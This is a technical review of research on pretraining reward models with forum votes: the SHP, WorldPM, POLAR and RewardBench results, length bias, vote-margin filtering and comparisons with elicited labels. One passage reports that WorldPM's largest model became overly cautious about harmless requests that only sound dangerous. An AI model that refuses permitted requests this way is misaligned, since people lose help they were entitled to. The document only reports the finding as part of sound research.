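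Wikipedia data helped even when used alone, as did Stack Exchange and Reddit data, so at least part of the benefit doesn't depend on votes. Another experiment supports this. Askell and colleagues kept the higher-scoring comment in each Reddit pair but replaced the other with text from a language model of about 3 billion parameters, so the reward model could do well just by telling human writing from machine writing. These pairs transferred much better to HellaSwag than the original ones did, and somewhat better to the summaries, with mixed results on ethics. Askell and colleagues suspect this is because HellaSwag and the summaries both contain machine-written text. Most reward models also score machine-written text, so the same advantage could apply in practice.

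### Good and bad labels instead of rankings

Askell and colleagues found that binarization, their switch from direct comparisons to "good" and "bad" labels, raised accuracy by an average of 5 percentage points after fine-tuning on 500 pairs and 2 points after fine-tuning on 5,000.

Their explanation is that a model trained on direct comparisons learns a detailed ranking, which it has to unlearn if the fine-tuning data rank things differently. They tested this with 676 meaningless symbols ranked in a random order. They made four scrambled copies of the ranking by swapping symbols 10, 40, 160 or 640 times, pretrained a model on each copy, and fine-tuned all of them on the original. The more scrambled the copy, the more fine-tuning data the model needed. Beyond a certain amount of scrambling, pretraining was worse than no pretraining. A model that had learned only which symbols were in the top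 half did about as well as one pretrained on a moderately scrambled ranking.

Coarse labels are therefore a compromise, because they carry less information but less of it can be wrong for the next task. The experiment also shows how votes could do harm if voters rank answers very differently from the annotators who provide the later labels. It can't show how much the two rankings differ in practice.

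### Why the preference loss was not enough

During pretraining, Askell and colleagues added a second loss to the usual one for preference pairs:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{total}} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{preference}} + \mathcal{L}_{\text{language}}$$

The language term trains the model to predict the better response word by word, as in ordinary language-model training. To see what each term contributed, they pretrained models on Reddit with either term alone or both.

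The preference loss alone helped when there were very few fine-tuning pairs, but with more pairs the model did worse than one without this pretraining. The language loss alone made almost no difference, so the benefit didn't come just from training on more forum text. Combining the two losses consistently worked better than using either alone. Askell and colleagues suggest that a model trained only on comparisons learns shortcuts, such as the length of a response or how often certain words appear. Training it to predict the text as well may push it towards features more related to meaning.

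### Stack Exchange, Reddit and Quora compared

WorldPM, by Alibaba's Qwen team and Fudan University, applied the idea to more data and larger models. As a first step, Wang and colleagues compared three forums by training Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, on 800,000 pairs from each. They tested the results on five benchmarks for reward models:

- PPE-Human contains the choices of people who used Chatbot Arena.
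- PPE-Objective pairs correct answers with incorrect ones, mainly in mathematics, coding and science.
- RMB contains GPT-4's preferences, which people then checked.
- RewardBench and RM-Bench cover chat, reasoning and safety, and include answers with deliberate mistakes.

| Benchmark | Stack Exchange | Stack Exchange, mathematics only | Reddit | Quora | ArmoRM, an existing reward model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
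| PPE-Human | 62.8% | 62.9% | 55.1% | 60.2% | 60.2% |
| PPE-Objective | 62.1% | 62.0% | 59.4% | 57.7% | 64.3% |
| RMB | 76.7% | 75.0% | 59.5% | 66.1% | 72.3% |
| RewardBench | 84.4% | 83.3% | 77.0% | 69.0% | 89.8% |
| RM-Bench | 72.5% | 75.0% | 60.7% | 60.9% | 75.4% |

Reward models pretrained on Stack Exchange votes did best of the three forums on every benchmark, and beat ArmoRM on two. Pairs from the mathematics site alone gave similar results, although most of the test questions have nothing to do with mathematics. The qualities these voters reward, such as completeness and relevance, seem to apply well beyond mathematics.

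Reddit data did worst at predicting what Chatbot Arena users chose, with 55.1% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. The low score may partly reflect how Wang and colleagues made the pairs. They don't describe a timing rule, and Reddit pairs built the way SHP builds them, from subreddits that value helpful answers, might do better.

RewardBench is also an easy test by now. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original questions with new, harder ones, and reward models scored about 20 points lower on average. The gaps between forums in the table are more informative than the high scores.

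### Fifteen million pairs

For the main experiment, Wang and colleagues trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters on about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, using each pair once. They measured the models' loss on 12 test sets throughout training and found three patterns.

The loss fell for all three sizes on adversarial tests, in which the worse answer looks good but contains a factual error, misses part of the question or wanders off topic. The decline followed a power law, with each doubling of the data cutting the loss by about the same proportion.

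On six objective tests, where one answer is correct and the other isn't, the benefit depended on the model's size. The smallest model did not improve on any of them. The middle one improved slightly on a basic coding test and on a test of following instructions, but got worse on harder tests of code and science. Only the 72-billion-parameter model improved on all six. One plausible reason is that a model must be able to recognise a correct answer before it can learn from votes to prefer one.

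On subjective tests, more data did not reduce the loss at any model size and sometimes raised it. These tests use the choices of Chatbot Arena users, GPT-4, and the trained annotators behind HelpSteer2.

Wang and colleagues highlight a sudden drop in the largest model's training loss after about 12.6 million pairs, which they interpret as the model learning a more general way to represent preferences. This is possible, but a drop in one model's training loss is weak evidence for it. They also report that larger batches, meaning more pairs per training step, gave better results. But every run in that comparison had 256 steps, so the run with batches of 40,000 used 16 times as much data as the run with batches of 2,500. The extra data could account for the improvement.

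Accuracy on the forum's own held-out votes also rose with training and size, but this is harder to interpret. *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference* notes that its own model for predicting popularity may recognise popular items from the original language-model training, because more copies of them appear across the web. The same could be true of famous Stack Exchange answers. This is less of a concern for benchmarks made of new machine-written answers.

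### Whether style explains the flat results

Wang and colleagues think the subjective results are flat partly because of style. Early in training, the model picked the answer voters preferred in 82% of pairs where it was the longer one, but in only 57% where it was the shorter one. As training continued, the first figure stayed about the same and the second rose slowly.

So the model started with a length bias and gradually reduced it. Its choices were more closely tied to length than the voters' were, though it didn't always choose the longer answer, which would have scored 100% on the first group and 0% on the second. Longer answers on Stack Exchange tend to get somewhat more votes, perhaps because they took more effort to write, and the model exaggerated this tendency before learning the exceptions.

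If Chatbot Arena users and GPT-4 like long, heavily formatted answers, a reward model that loses its length bias will disagree with them more often. Its judgement of content could improve while its score stays flat. To check this, Wang and colleagues combined the reward model's scores with measures of style:

$$R = \alpha D + \beta \cdot Z$$

Here *D* is the difference between the model's scores for two answers, and *Z* holds the differences in length and in the number of lists, headings and bold phrases. The weights α and β were chosen to best fit the test labels. The resulting loss was then compared with the loss when β is zero, so that style has no effect.

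Adjusting for style made a large difference on the labels from Chatbot Arena and GPT-4, and the difference grew with training and model size, as the explanation predicts. With the adjustment, the largest model beat the mid-sized one on every subjective test except GPT-4's, where it was slightly behind.

Wang and colleagues got similar results when they had Qwen2.5-7B write 256 answers to each question and used the reward model to choose one. The chosen answers got shorter as vote training progressed. On Arena Hard, whose AI judge is told to value concise answers, results kept improving until about 10 million pairs. On AlpacaEval, whose judge only has to pick the best output, the 72-billion-parameter model did best after 0.6 million pairs.

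Style can't be the whole explanation, though. The adjustment hardly affected HelpSteer2's labels, yet the loss on them didn't fall with more training either. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't explain the lack of improvement with more data, even after controlling for style.

Overconfidence could also explain why some of the curves go up, but not why the adjusted results were still flat, because the weight α rescales the scores to whatever size fits best and so corrects for overconfidence. Suppose a reward model ranks 65% of pairs correctly and the two scores in each pair always differ by half a point. Its average loss is about 0.65. If the gap grows to two points with the same choices, the loss rises to 0.83.

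Models trained only on Stack Exchange votes also fall short of the accuracy that is possible. After fine-tuning on 800,000 other pairs, the largest model agreed with Chatbot Arena users 68.9% of the time, several points more than the 7-billion-parameter models did with Stack Exchange votes alone. The most likely remaining explanation is that Stack Exchange voters and chatbot users want partly different things.

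The type of reward model may matter too. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested reward models on preferences between pieces of writing after removing differences in objective quality. Standard reward models, which output a single number, were right 52.7% of the time, and those with 27 billion parameters did worse than those with 7 billion. Reward models that wrote out their reasoning first reached 81.8%. If that result holds more widely, training a model that only outputs a number on votes may do little to improve its judgments of taste.

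### Fine-tuning after WorldPM

Vote pretraining can still be useful if it gives fine-tuning a better starting point. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned their 7- and 72-billion-parameter models on three datasets, both with and without WorldPM pretraining. They report many of the gains as relative percentages, which look larger than the changes in accuracy. For example, an increase from 60.75% to 69.30% on a coding test appears as 14.08%. The table instead shows the average change in percentage points across their eight objective and three adversarial tests.

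| Fine-tuning data | Pairs | Objective, 7B | Objective, 72B | Adversarial, 7B | Adversarial, 72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 7,000 | +2.6 | +5.2 | +4.8 | +3.4 |
| UltraFeedback | 100,000 | +2.1 | +3.3 | +1.4 | −0.5 |
| RLHFlow | 800,000 | +1.6 | +0.8 | +1.3 | −0.4 |

The benefit shrinks as the fine-tuning data grow, and Askell and colleagues found the same with much smaller sets. For the largest model, fine-tuning on 800,000 other pairs nearly eliminates it. The three datasets also differ in quality and content, so size may not be the only reason.

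Accuracy on the choices of Chatbot Arena users rose in all six comparisons, by between 0.6 and 1.9 points. This modest gain suggests that the model learned something from votes that helps with subjective judgements, even though more votes alone didn't improve them. Safety results were mixed for the 72-billion-parameter model. Late in vote training, its loss increased on requests that sound harmful but aren't, such as questions about weapons in a video game. Wang and colleagues think the model had become too cautious about them.

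They also fine-tuned versions of the largest model already trained on 5, 10 and 15 million vote-based pairs. Much of the improvement had appeared by 5 million pairs. After that, the objective scores rose fairly steadily and the others fluctuated.

These gains are surprising because WorldPM uses only the preference loss, which Askell and colleagues found transferred poorly. Scale may partly explain the difference. The WorldPM models relied on length at first and needed millions of pairs to stop doing so, whereas the Reddit set that Askell and colleagues used for their main test had only 1.1 million. But transfer was also poor with their larger Stack Exchange set, so newer base models or much larger batches may also matter. Nobody has yet compared the two losses at WorldPM's scale.

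The two projects also differ in how they use the pairs. Wang and colleagues say they follow the earlier finding that "binary" training works better, but their loss compares two answers directly. Askell and colleagues call this method "ranked" training, and it did worse in their tests. Labeling each answer "good" or "bad" separately might therefore improve WorldPM further.

### Results in reinforcement learning

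Wang and colleagues also tested whether a better reward model produces a better language model. They trained two 72-billion-parameter reward models on Alibaba's own preference data, one starting from WorldPM, and used each in reinforcement learning on the language model QwQ-32B.

| Test | Without WorldPM | With WorldPM |
|---|---|---|
| Internal: code | 56.6 | 64.5 |
| Internal: following instructions | 61.2 | 66.2 |
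| Internal: creative writing | 73.5 | 78.1 |
| Internal: mathematics | 60.1 | 62.4 |
| Internal: open questions | 70.3 | 71.4 |
| Arena Hard | 91.1 | 93.1 |
| AlpacaEval | 90.9 | 91.0 |

The language model trained with WorldPM did better on every test, though the gain on AlpacaEval was negligible. The internal tests follow Arena Hard's method, and Arena Hard's judge gives higher scores to concise answers, which WorldPM also tends to score highly. Some of the improvement may therefore come from this similarity between the reward model and the judge. Other researchers can't easily check the results because the data and most of the tests are private.

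Wang and colleagues note that developers now rely less on reward models for objective tasks, because programs can check mathematics and code, and a search can help verify facts. Reward models are hardest to replace in areas without such checks, such as creative writing, but more votes improved WorldPM's own predictions least in these areas. Wang and colleagues therefore recommend better annotation over more pretraining data for them. However, their creative writing score rose by more than their mathematics score, which is some evidence against this recommendation.

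### The dispute over vote margins

Stanford suggests keeping only pairs with a large score ratio, but Wang and colleagues found that the size of the vote lead made little difference on Stack Exchange. They divided pairs into four groups by lead, and accuracy across the groups ranged from 62.3% to 63.1% on PPE-Human and from 59.3% to 60.5% on PPE-Objective.

Stanford's evidence comes from a model trained on askculinary, the cooking subreddit. One version learned only from pairs with a ratio of at least 2, with no more than five pairs per post. On test pairs with a ratio below 3.5, it was more accurate than the version trained without these limits, and Stanford saw no real downside on the other pairs. It would be surprising if dropping close pairs from training improved predictions on close pairs. The improvement could also come from the limit on pairs per post, which reduces overfitting to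 a few busy threads.

The two projects also measured different things. Stanford tested how well the model predicts votes in the same subreddit, while Wang and colleagues tested how well it predicts other people's choices and correct answers. A narrow vote lead may be a noisy measure of Reddit users' opinions and still teach a model, on average, what a better answer looks like. Reddit's stronger sorting effects and looser moderation could also make a small lead less meaningful there than on a Stack Exchange programming site.

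WorldPM's comparison could hide a benefit from clearer labels. An answer can lead by 11 votes only if enough people voted, so the group with wide leads contains more popular questions. These may be easier or more general, and therefore less useful for training.

On current evidence, developers using Stack Exchange data have little reason to discard pairs with narrow vote leads, especially since these make up so much of the data. For Reddit, Stanford's advice is reasonable but not well tested. A fairer test would train on equal numbers of SHP pairs from each range of score ratios, with the same limit on pairs per post, and measure accuracy on both Reddit votes and outside benchmarks.

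### Filtering pairs with another reward model

A developer can also try to remove bad labels with a second reward model. Wang and colleagues scored both answers in each pair with an existing 72-billion-parameter Qwen reward model, and dropped the pair if the answer with fewer votes scored higher.

Filtering raised the Quora model's accuracy from 69.0% to 85.4% on RewardBench, from 60.9% to 74.4% on RM-Bench and from 66.1% to 76.1% on RMB. The Stack Exchange model gained no more than 2 points on any benchmark and lost 0.4 on RMB. After filtering, the two models performed about equally well. A larger test with 2 million Stack Exchange pairs and a second filter, Athene-70B, also produced only small improvements, and applying both filters was no better than applying one.

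Wang and colleagues argue that developers should treat contradictions between votes as genuine differences in what people prefer, rather than as noise that is common on Quora and rare on Stack Exchange. They initially expected noise and put considerable effort into filtering it out, but changed their minds after training models on the pairs that the filter had rejected. These models scored far below chance, at 35–36% on PPE-Objective and 16–20% on RewardBench. With their choices reversed, they would have done nearly as well as models trained on the pairs that the filter kept. Wang and colleagues conclude that the filter merely selects pairs that match its existing preferences, and they recommend letting the model learn what the votes have in common.

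The first part of this argument is convincing. Suppose someone labelled every pair by tossing a coin and then applied the filter. Only the labels that matched the filter's own would survive, so a model trained on them would learn to reproduce the filter's labels, even though the original labels were random. The large improvement for Quora is therefore weak evidence about Quora's voters. A developer who trusts the filter could use it to label all the pairs without votes.

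The same example weakens the second part. Coin tosses would also have produced a rejected set that trains a model to score below chance, so the result can't show that the rejected votes were genuine preferences rather than mistakes. Also, one answer in each PPE-Objective pair is wrong, and a developer would not want a model to prefer it even if the votes were sincere. To find out what the filter removes, researchers would need a judgement independent of both the votes and the filter. For instance, they could run the code in a sample of rejected programming answers, or ask specialists to compare the answers without seeing the scores.

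### Pretraining without votes

Votes now compete with other cheap sources of training data. In the most direct comparison, Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, pretrained a reward model called POLAR without any preferences. It sees three responses to a prompt, two from the same language model and one from another, and learns to give a higher score to the matching two. If *a₁* and *a₂* come from one model and *b* from the other, the loss for prompt *x* is:

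$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, a_1, a_2) - r(x, a_1, b)\big)$$

Developers can generate as many of these examples as their budget allows. People then rank a smaller number of responses, and fine-tuning on these rankings trains POLAR to score a response by how closely it matches a good reference answer.

Dou and colleagues compared POLAR with five other reward models, including a version of WorldPM fine-tuned on UltraFeedback. They used each one to train four language models and averaged the results over 20 benchmarks:

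| Language model | Before training | With WorldPM (72B) | With POLAR (7B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternLM3-8B | 56.5 | 60.5 | 63.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 47.4 | 49.6 | 56.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 55.0 | 58.8 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 64.5 | 67.2 | 70.5 |

WorldPM was the best of the five conventional reward models in all four cases. This is useful evidence from a mostly separate team, but it was also by far the largest of the five models. POLAR beat WorldPM in every case with about a tenth of the parameters.

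But POLAR had a reference answer for every question during this training, and WorldPM did not. Dou and colleagues measured the effect using InternLM3-8B. A 7-billion-parameter reward model with references but no pretraining reached 60.8, and one with neither reached 59.7. Pretraining therefore added 2.4 points and the references about 1. WorldPM, at 60.5, was less than a point ahead of the much smaller model with no references or pretraining. The two learned from different human or machine judgements during fine-tuning, so this comparison doesn't isolate the value of the votes either.

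Other projects try to get more from existing data. *GRAM-R²* (2025) trains a reward model on labels the model itself assigned to new examples, which saves annotation but risks reinforcing its mistakes. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) uses preference data selected jointly by people and AI systems. It reports that none of the popular open preference datasets, alone or combined, matched this selection, and concludes that collecting more pairs is not enough. WorldPM's results on subjective tests support that conclusion, but its results on adversarial tests show that more pairs can help when they come from one consistent source.

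Votes can also provide the standard for evaluating other reward models. *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (2026) trains a large judge on vote-based preferences between Reddit stories, then measures smaller reward models by how well they agree with it. The judge can compare any two stories on demand, which makes large experiments practical. According to the paper, the judge learned the ordering implied by its source data and does not supply new human judgements, so any bias in the votes becomes part of the standard.

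Benchmarks can miss such differences between reward models. *Unsupervised Multimodal Reward Modeling* (2026) trained a reward model for images to prefer real captions to altered ones, without any human preferences. Two versions, trained on different halves of the altered captions, tied on a standard benchmark but differed by 6.4 points at detecting false statements about an image. Reward models trained on different sets of forum pairs, such as those with narrow and wide vote leads, may likewise have learned different things even if their benchmark scores are similar.

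## Reward models trained on votes compared with those trained on elicited labels

To compare votes and elicited labels fairly, researchers would train the same language model on equal numbers of pairs of each kind and give both versions the same tests. In the main published comparisons, the base model, the amount of data or the kind of text also differs, so a gap between two scores can have several causes.

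### SteamSHP's accuracy on each kind of label

Stanford released two reward models, called SteamSHP, along with SHP. The larger, SteamSHP-XL, has 3 billion parameters and chose the preferred response in 72.8% of test pairs. The smaller has 780 million parameters and reached 72.0%. Both were trained on the votes in SHP and the helpfulness labels in HH-RLHF, and both figures combine test pairs from the two sources.

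ATYUN's *SteamSHP flan t5 xl*, a copy of Stanford's description of the larger model, lists accuracy separately for HH-RLHF (73.1%) and for each SHP subreddit, from 67.4% on askbaking to 80.7% on legaladvice. The overall figure of 72.8% is lower than the plain average of these 19 results, so it is evidently an average over all pairs, each weighted equally. If so, accuracy on SHP alone was about 72.7%.

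The two accuracy figures are almost the same but aren't directly comparable, because an HH-RLHF label records one person's choice, while an SHP label combines many people's votes. If 80% of people preferred response A in every pair, a model that always picked A would match 80% of labels from single annotators, but 94% of labels decided by a majority of five independent people. An accuracy of 73% would be close to the maximum for the single-annotator labels and far below it for the majority labels.

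*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) puts the maximum accuracy on older elicited test sets such as HH-RLHF at between 60% and 70%, because annotators disagree so often. One model in the paper scores 75.7% on the HH-RLHF helpfulness test, so the maximum there must be somewhat higher.

The maximum achievable accuracy is harder to estimate for votes than for elicited labels. Pooling votes reduces the effect of individual disagreement, but exposure and herding add other errors, and predicting those errors also raises a model's measured accuracy. Accuracy also depends on which pairs are in the test. RewardBench includes 1,741 SHP pairs that Lambert and colleagues filtered for wider vote margins. SteamSHP-XL was correct on 79.6% of them, about 7 percentage points higher than on the unfiltered pairs.

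### Vote-trained and label-trained models on the same pairs

RewardBench evaluates many reward models on the same tests, which include several older preference datasets. The most useful comparison for SteamSHP-XL is with hh_rlhf_rm_open_llama_3b, which also has about 3 billion parameters and whose name indicates training on HH-RLHF. The table also includes UltraRM, which was trained on SHP and several elicited datasets. RewardBench tests GPT-4 Turbo as a prompted judge. Tülu 2 is a chat model trained with direct preference optimization on machine-written responses.

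| Model | SHP votes | HH-RLHF helpfulness | Ranked summaries | MT Bench, human choices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SteamSHP-XL (3B) | 79.6% | 63.3% | 53.2% | 64.9% |
| HH-RLHF model (3B) | 63.1% | 75.7% | 58.1% | 61.8% |
| UltraRM (13B) | 75.8% | 66.9% | 69.4% | 66.4% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 66.8% | 68.3% | 68.1% | 71.6% |
| Tülu 2 (70B) | 45.4% | 51.6% | 55.8% | 63.9% |

Each of the two small models does far better on the kind of data it was mainly trained on. The HH-RLHF model still predicts Reddit votes better than chance, so the two kinds of preference overlap. MT Bench is the fairest of these tests because it contains people's choices between chatbot answers and isn't in either model's known training data. SteamSHP-XL scores 3 points higher there, so there is no sign that adding votes reduced its accuracy on ordinary chat. But the lead can't be attributed to votes, because the two models started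 from different language models and SteamSHP-XL was also trained on HH-RLHF labels.

SteamSHP-XL's 63.3% on HH-RLHF is about 10 points below the figure in Stanford's own test, but the two tests used different samples. RewardBench uses 6,192 helpfulness pairs. Stanford's test had 20,753 pairs, of which 18,409 would be SHP's test set, leaving 2,344 from HH-RLHF. Stanford also skipped any pair it could not shorten to 500 tokens (pieces of words), which would exclude many long conversations. SHP has only single questions and replies, so a model trained largely on it may do worst on long conversations.

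Tülu 2 does worse than chance on SHP, as do most of the other chat models that Lambert and colleagues tested using rewards derived from direct preference optimization. SOLAR, a 10.7-billion-parameter chat model, picked the comment with more votes 36.3% of the time. These models were trained on machine-written answers and may give low rewards to people's forum comments. Their results are also sensitive to length, because this method adds up a value for every word in a response to get its reward. Scores well below 50% suggest a consistent bias of this kind rather than unfamiliarity alone.

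### Length, safety and reasoning

RewardBench's main score comes mostly from pairs in which one response is better for a reason that people have checked, such as a bug in the other response. Random guessing would score 50. SteamSHP-XL scored 49.4, but the HH-RLHF model of the same size scored slightly lower, at 48.8, so the result doesn't show that training on votes taught SteamSHP-XL nothing.

*HelpSteer2*, by Wang, Dong and colleagues at Nvidia, provides a way to separate the effect of the data from that of the base model. They trained Meta's 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 on several sets of elicited labels and tested each version on RewardBench.

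| Training data and model size | Chat | Difficult chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHP and HH-RLHF helpfulness, 3B (SteamSHP-XL) | 85.5% | 36.8% | 29.0% | 38.4% |
| HH-RLHF, 3B | 81.8% | 37.3% | 35.1% | 32.8% |
| HH-RLHF, 70B | 94.4% | 54.6% | 81.2% | 65.6% |
| HelpSteer, 70B | 93.3% | 59.7% | 56.8% | 54.9% |
| HelpSteer2, 70B | 91.3% | 80.3% | 92.8% | 90.7% |

With HH-RLHF as the training data, using the larger, newer base model raised scores by 33 points on reasoning and 17 on difficult chat, so much of SteamSHP-XL's weakness in these categories probably comes from its small, older base model. The subjects covered by the training data seem to matter less than one might expect. None of SHP's 18 subreddits is about programming, but Nvidia also removed programming questions from HelpSteer2, and the model trained on it still scored 90.7% on a category made up of mathematics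 and code.

SteamSHP-XL's results within the chat category suggest that it relied on length. On two sets of answers from AlpacaEval, a test of general instructions, it was right 93.0% and 98.9% of the time. On a third set, where Lambert and colleagues chose two language models whose answers had nearly the same average length, it was right 69.5% of the time. Length most likely explains the drop, because the gap in quality between the language models was about as large in the third set as in the second. The HH-RLHF model also fell between the second and third sets, from 96.8% to 64.2%, so length bias is not specific to models trained on votes.

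In the mathematics pairs, which each contained a correct, human-written solution and a machine-written one with an error, SteamSHP-XL chose the correct solution only 23.3% of the time and the HH-RLHF model only 10.7%. Machine-written solutions tend to spell out more steps, which could explain why both models favored them. On the programming pairs, where the two versions often differ by only one or two symbols, both models performed close to chance.

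SteamSHP-XL scored low on safety simply because it had little training data on when to refuse. When one response refused a dangerous request and the other complied, it preferred the refusal only 3% of the time. SHP contains almost no toxic material, and Stanford warns against using it to reduce harm. A model can't learn when to refuse from the HH-RLHF helpfulness labels either. The small HH-RLHF model was probably trained on only the helpfulness half of that dataset too, since its accuracy on the harmlessness half was 41.8%. It preferred the refusal in 6% of the dangerous cases, so elicited labels also fail to show a model when to refuse if annotators are asked only about helpfulness.

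### What careful annotation adds

With the same base model, a reward model trained on the elicited labels in HelpSteer2 averaged 88.8% over the four categories, while one trained on those in the original HelpSteer averaged 66.1%. A comparison of votes with elicited labels can therefore have very different results depending on which elicited labels the researchers choose.

In HelpSteer, one annotator rated each response. In HelpSteer2, at least three people rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, and two more joined if the first three disagreed strongly. Agreement on helpfulness, on a scale where 1 is perfect, started at 0.47. It rose to 0.71 after Nvidia and its contractor clarified the instructions and removed unreliable annotators, and to 0.79 after a final round of filtering. About half of all the annotations were discarded.

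Developers can't question voters in this way. The HelpSteer2 annotators also seem to have paid little attention to response length, since its correlation with their helpfulness ratings was only 0.08, compared with 0.20 in the original HelpSteer.

Better labelling is probably not the only reason for the gain, because HelpSteer2 also has more varied questions and responses from stronger language models. The gain also doesn't extend to RewardBench's older preference datasets, which include SHP. On those, the HelpSteer2 model averaged 66.5%, slightly below the other three versions of Llama 3 that Wang and colleagues trained. Labels that are excellent for teaching a model to recognise correct answers don't necessarily help it predict what a particular group of people liked.

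### Adding constructed pairs to Stack Exchange votes

Rosset, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *Axiomatic Preference Modeling for Longform Question Answering*, tested directly what a reward model trained only on votes is missing. Their main model has 220 million parameters. They began with 905,000 Stack Exchange questions and treated the answer with more votes as better. Unlike the Bradley-Terry loss, their loss takes the size of the vote lead into account:

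$$\mathcal{L} = \max\big(0,\ \lambda - [f(x^+) - f(x^-)]\big), \qquad \lambda = \log_{10}\frac{\text{votes}^+}{\text{votes}^-}$$

Here *f* is the model's score, *x⁺* the better answer and *x⁻* the worse one. The loss falls to zero once the better answer scores λ higher than the worse one. λ is 1 point when the better answer has ten times as many votes, and 0.3 when it has twice as many.

They then added pairs built according to five principles, or axioms, most of them with the help of ChatGPT:

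- An answer to the question beats an answer to a related question.
- A ChatGPT answer that uses relevant sources beats one written without them.
- A ChatGPT answer beats a version with believable errors inserted.
- An answer based on relevant sources beats one based on irrelevant sources.
- A combination of the two highest-voted answers beats the answers with fewer votes.

People checked samples of each kind, and the researchers dropped any kind in which the checkers preferred fewer than 70% of the intended winners. The researchers fixed λ at 0.25 for constructed pairs without votes.

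For the main test, at least three annotators compared machine-written answers to 500 difficult research questions. The table shows how often each version of the model agreed with the majority. The last column covers only pairs with one answer from GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, and one from ChatGPT.

| Training pairs | All answers | GPT-4 against ChatGPT |
|---|---|---|
| Votes only | 38.3% | 28.0% |
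| Plus answers to related questions | 34.2% | 16.0% |
| Plus answers with and without sources | 56.5% | 66.4% |
| Plus inserted errors and irrelevant sources | 65.9% | 80.4% |
| Plus combined answers | 66.8% | 82.0% |

The reward model trained only on votes did worse than guessing. Annotators preferred GPT-4's answer to ChatGPT's 94% of the time, but the model usually chose ChatGPT's. Guessing would have matched the annotators about 50% of the time, so the better machine-written answers must have had something in common with answers that got fewer votes on Stack Exchange. Rosset and colleagues attribute the result to differences in style, noise in the votes, and the lack of off-topic answers in the training data.

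The results in the table support the first of these explanations. Adding off-topic answers written by people didn't help on this test, but adding machine-written pairs raised agreement by 22 points, even though the votes in the training data were just as noisy as before. All versions trained for the same number of steps, so longer training doesn't explain the improvement. Some of it may reflect similarity between the new pairs and the test, since several of the test answers came from systems that searched the web. But agreement rose even more on the pairs in the last column, where GPT-4 and ChatGPT answered without searching.

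Training on off-topic answers did help with a different task. The researchers mixed each question's real answers with about 40 answers to related questions and measured how high the model ranked the real answer with the most votes, on a scale where 100 means always first. The score rose from 31.2 with votes alone to 64.3 with the first axiom. Like DialogRPT's vote model, the votes-only model was trained on too few off-topic replies to recognise them.

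The constructed pairs introduce their own bias. In the last kind, the better answer is always machine-written and the worse one usually isn't, so a model can learn to favour ChatGPT's style. A 7-billion-parameter version scored ChatGPT's combined answer above the top-voted human answer 99.0% of the time. When the researchers had GPT-4 set the margins for the constructed pairs instead, this fell to 59.0%. The lower figure is more believable because it is close to the rate at which annotators preferred ChatGPT's answers to the top-voted human ones, which was 57%.

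Results were weaker on another set of elicited labels, in which people chose between the two answers in each of 17,622 pairs. The answers came from WebGPT, an OpenAI language model that answers questions by searching the web. The model trained only on votes agreed with 51.1% of people's choices, and the version with all five axioms agreed with 58.1%. Always choosing the longer answer would have scored 56.7%. A 7-billion-parameter reward model that Hugging Face had trained on Stack Exchange votes scored 56.1%, so a larger model alone wasn't enough to fix this. OpenAssistant's reward model scored 76.5%, but it had trained on data from the same source.

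These results show that a fairly small model can learn from votes to misjudge machine-written text, and that a developer can correct much of this error without collecting many new human judgements. None of them compares votes with an equal number of elicited labels.

### Votes on short stories

Votes do better in creative writing, where readers' enjoyment is much of what a reward model should predict. In LitBench, Fein and colleagues compared reward models trained on r/WritingPrompts votes with general language models that were only prompted to pick the better story. The best prompted model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed with the voters on 73% of test pairs, while the best reward models agreed on 78%.

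The trained models had an advantage because their training and test labels came from the same subreddit. A prompted judge's preferences might be reasonable but differ from those of r/WritingPrompts voters. To check for this, Fein and colleagues asked people in an online study to compare new stories written by language models, and the reward models' rankings tended to match the readers' choices. Preferences learned from human-written stories can therefore apply to machine-written ones. This differs from the result on research questions, perhaps because the LitBench models were larger, or because what makes a story enjoyable depends less on who wrote it.

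### Mixing votes with a developer's own labels

Meta trained the reward models for Llama 2, its 2023 family of open models, on both kinds of data. It combined more than a million comparisons of its own with public datasets, including about a million Stack Exchange pairs and some 75,000 from SHP. In the Llama 2 paper, Meta reported no sign that the public data made the reward models worse. It kept that data in the hope that more variety would help the models generalise and make them harder to exploit. This is some evidence that votes do no harm in a large mixture, but Meta didn't report their effect separately from that of the other public data.

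UltraRM has the same limitation. It scored 75.8% on SHP and did better than SteamSHP-XL in every category of RewardBench, but it is four times as large and was also trained on several other datasets. PairRM, a 400-million-parameter model, was right on only 58.7% of the SHP pairs, even though, according to Lambert and colleagues, its training data included SHP.

### From human-written to machine-written responses

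People wrote all the comments in SHP, but newer preference datasets consist almost entirely of text written by language models. In HelpSteer2, for example, people wrote 5.9% of the responses.

This has changed which differences between responses a reward model has to detect. In HelpSteer2, the average response scored 3.64 out of 4 for coherence, so incoherent writing seldom decided which response was better. Correctness correlated with helpfulness at 0.94, up from 0.85 in the original HelpSteer. A reward model for current chatbots mostly compares two fluent answers, one of which may contain a mistake. Forum votes often depend on other differences, such as thoroughness or humour.

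Benchmarks have also moved away from forum votes. The original RewardBench gave its older preference datasets half the weight of its other categories, partly because they were noisy and had no clearly defined task. *HelpSteer2* left them out of the main score. RewardBench 2, released by Malik and colleagues in 2025, dropped them altogether, including SHP. Malik and colleagues preferred tests of correctness because human preferences are subjective. Most of the benchmark's 1,865 questions are unpublished ones that people had put to chatbots. For most questions, the reward model has to find the one correct response among four. Reward models no longer get direct credit on this benchmark for predicting forum votes well.

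The best reward model in a 2025 comparison was the 8-billion-parameter version of Skywork-Reward-V2, which scored 84.1% and was trained on pairs that people and AI systems had selected together. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general language model prompted to act as a judge, scored 79.5%. Among recent reward models, WorldPM is the clearest example of one that depends on votes, but even its developers fine-tuned it on other preferences before using it in reinforcement learning. Most of the leading companies disclose very little about their training data, so it is unknown how common votes are in it. For Llama 3, Meta reported only that it had used 10 million examples for fine-tuning and preference training combined.

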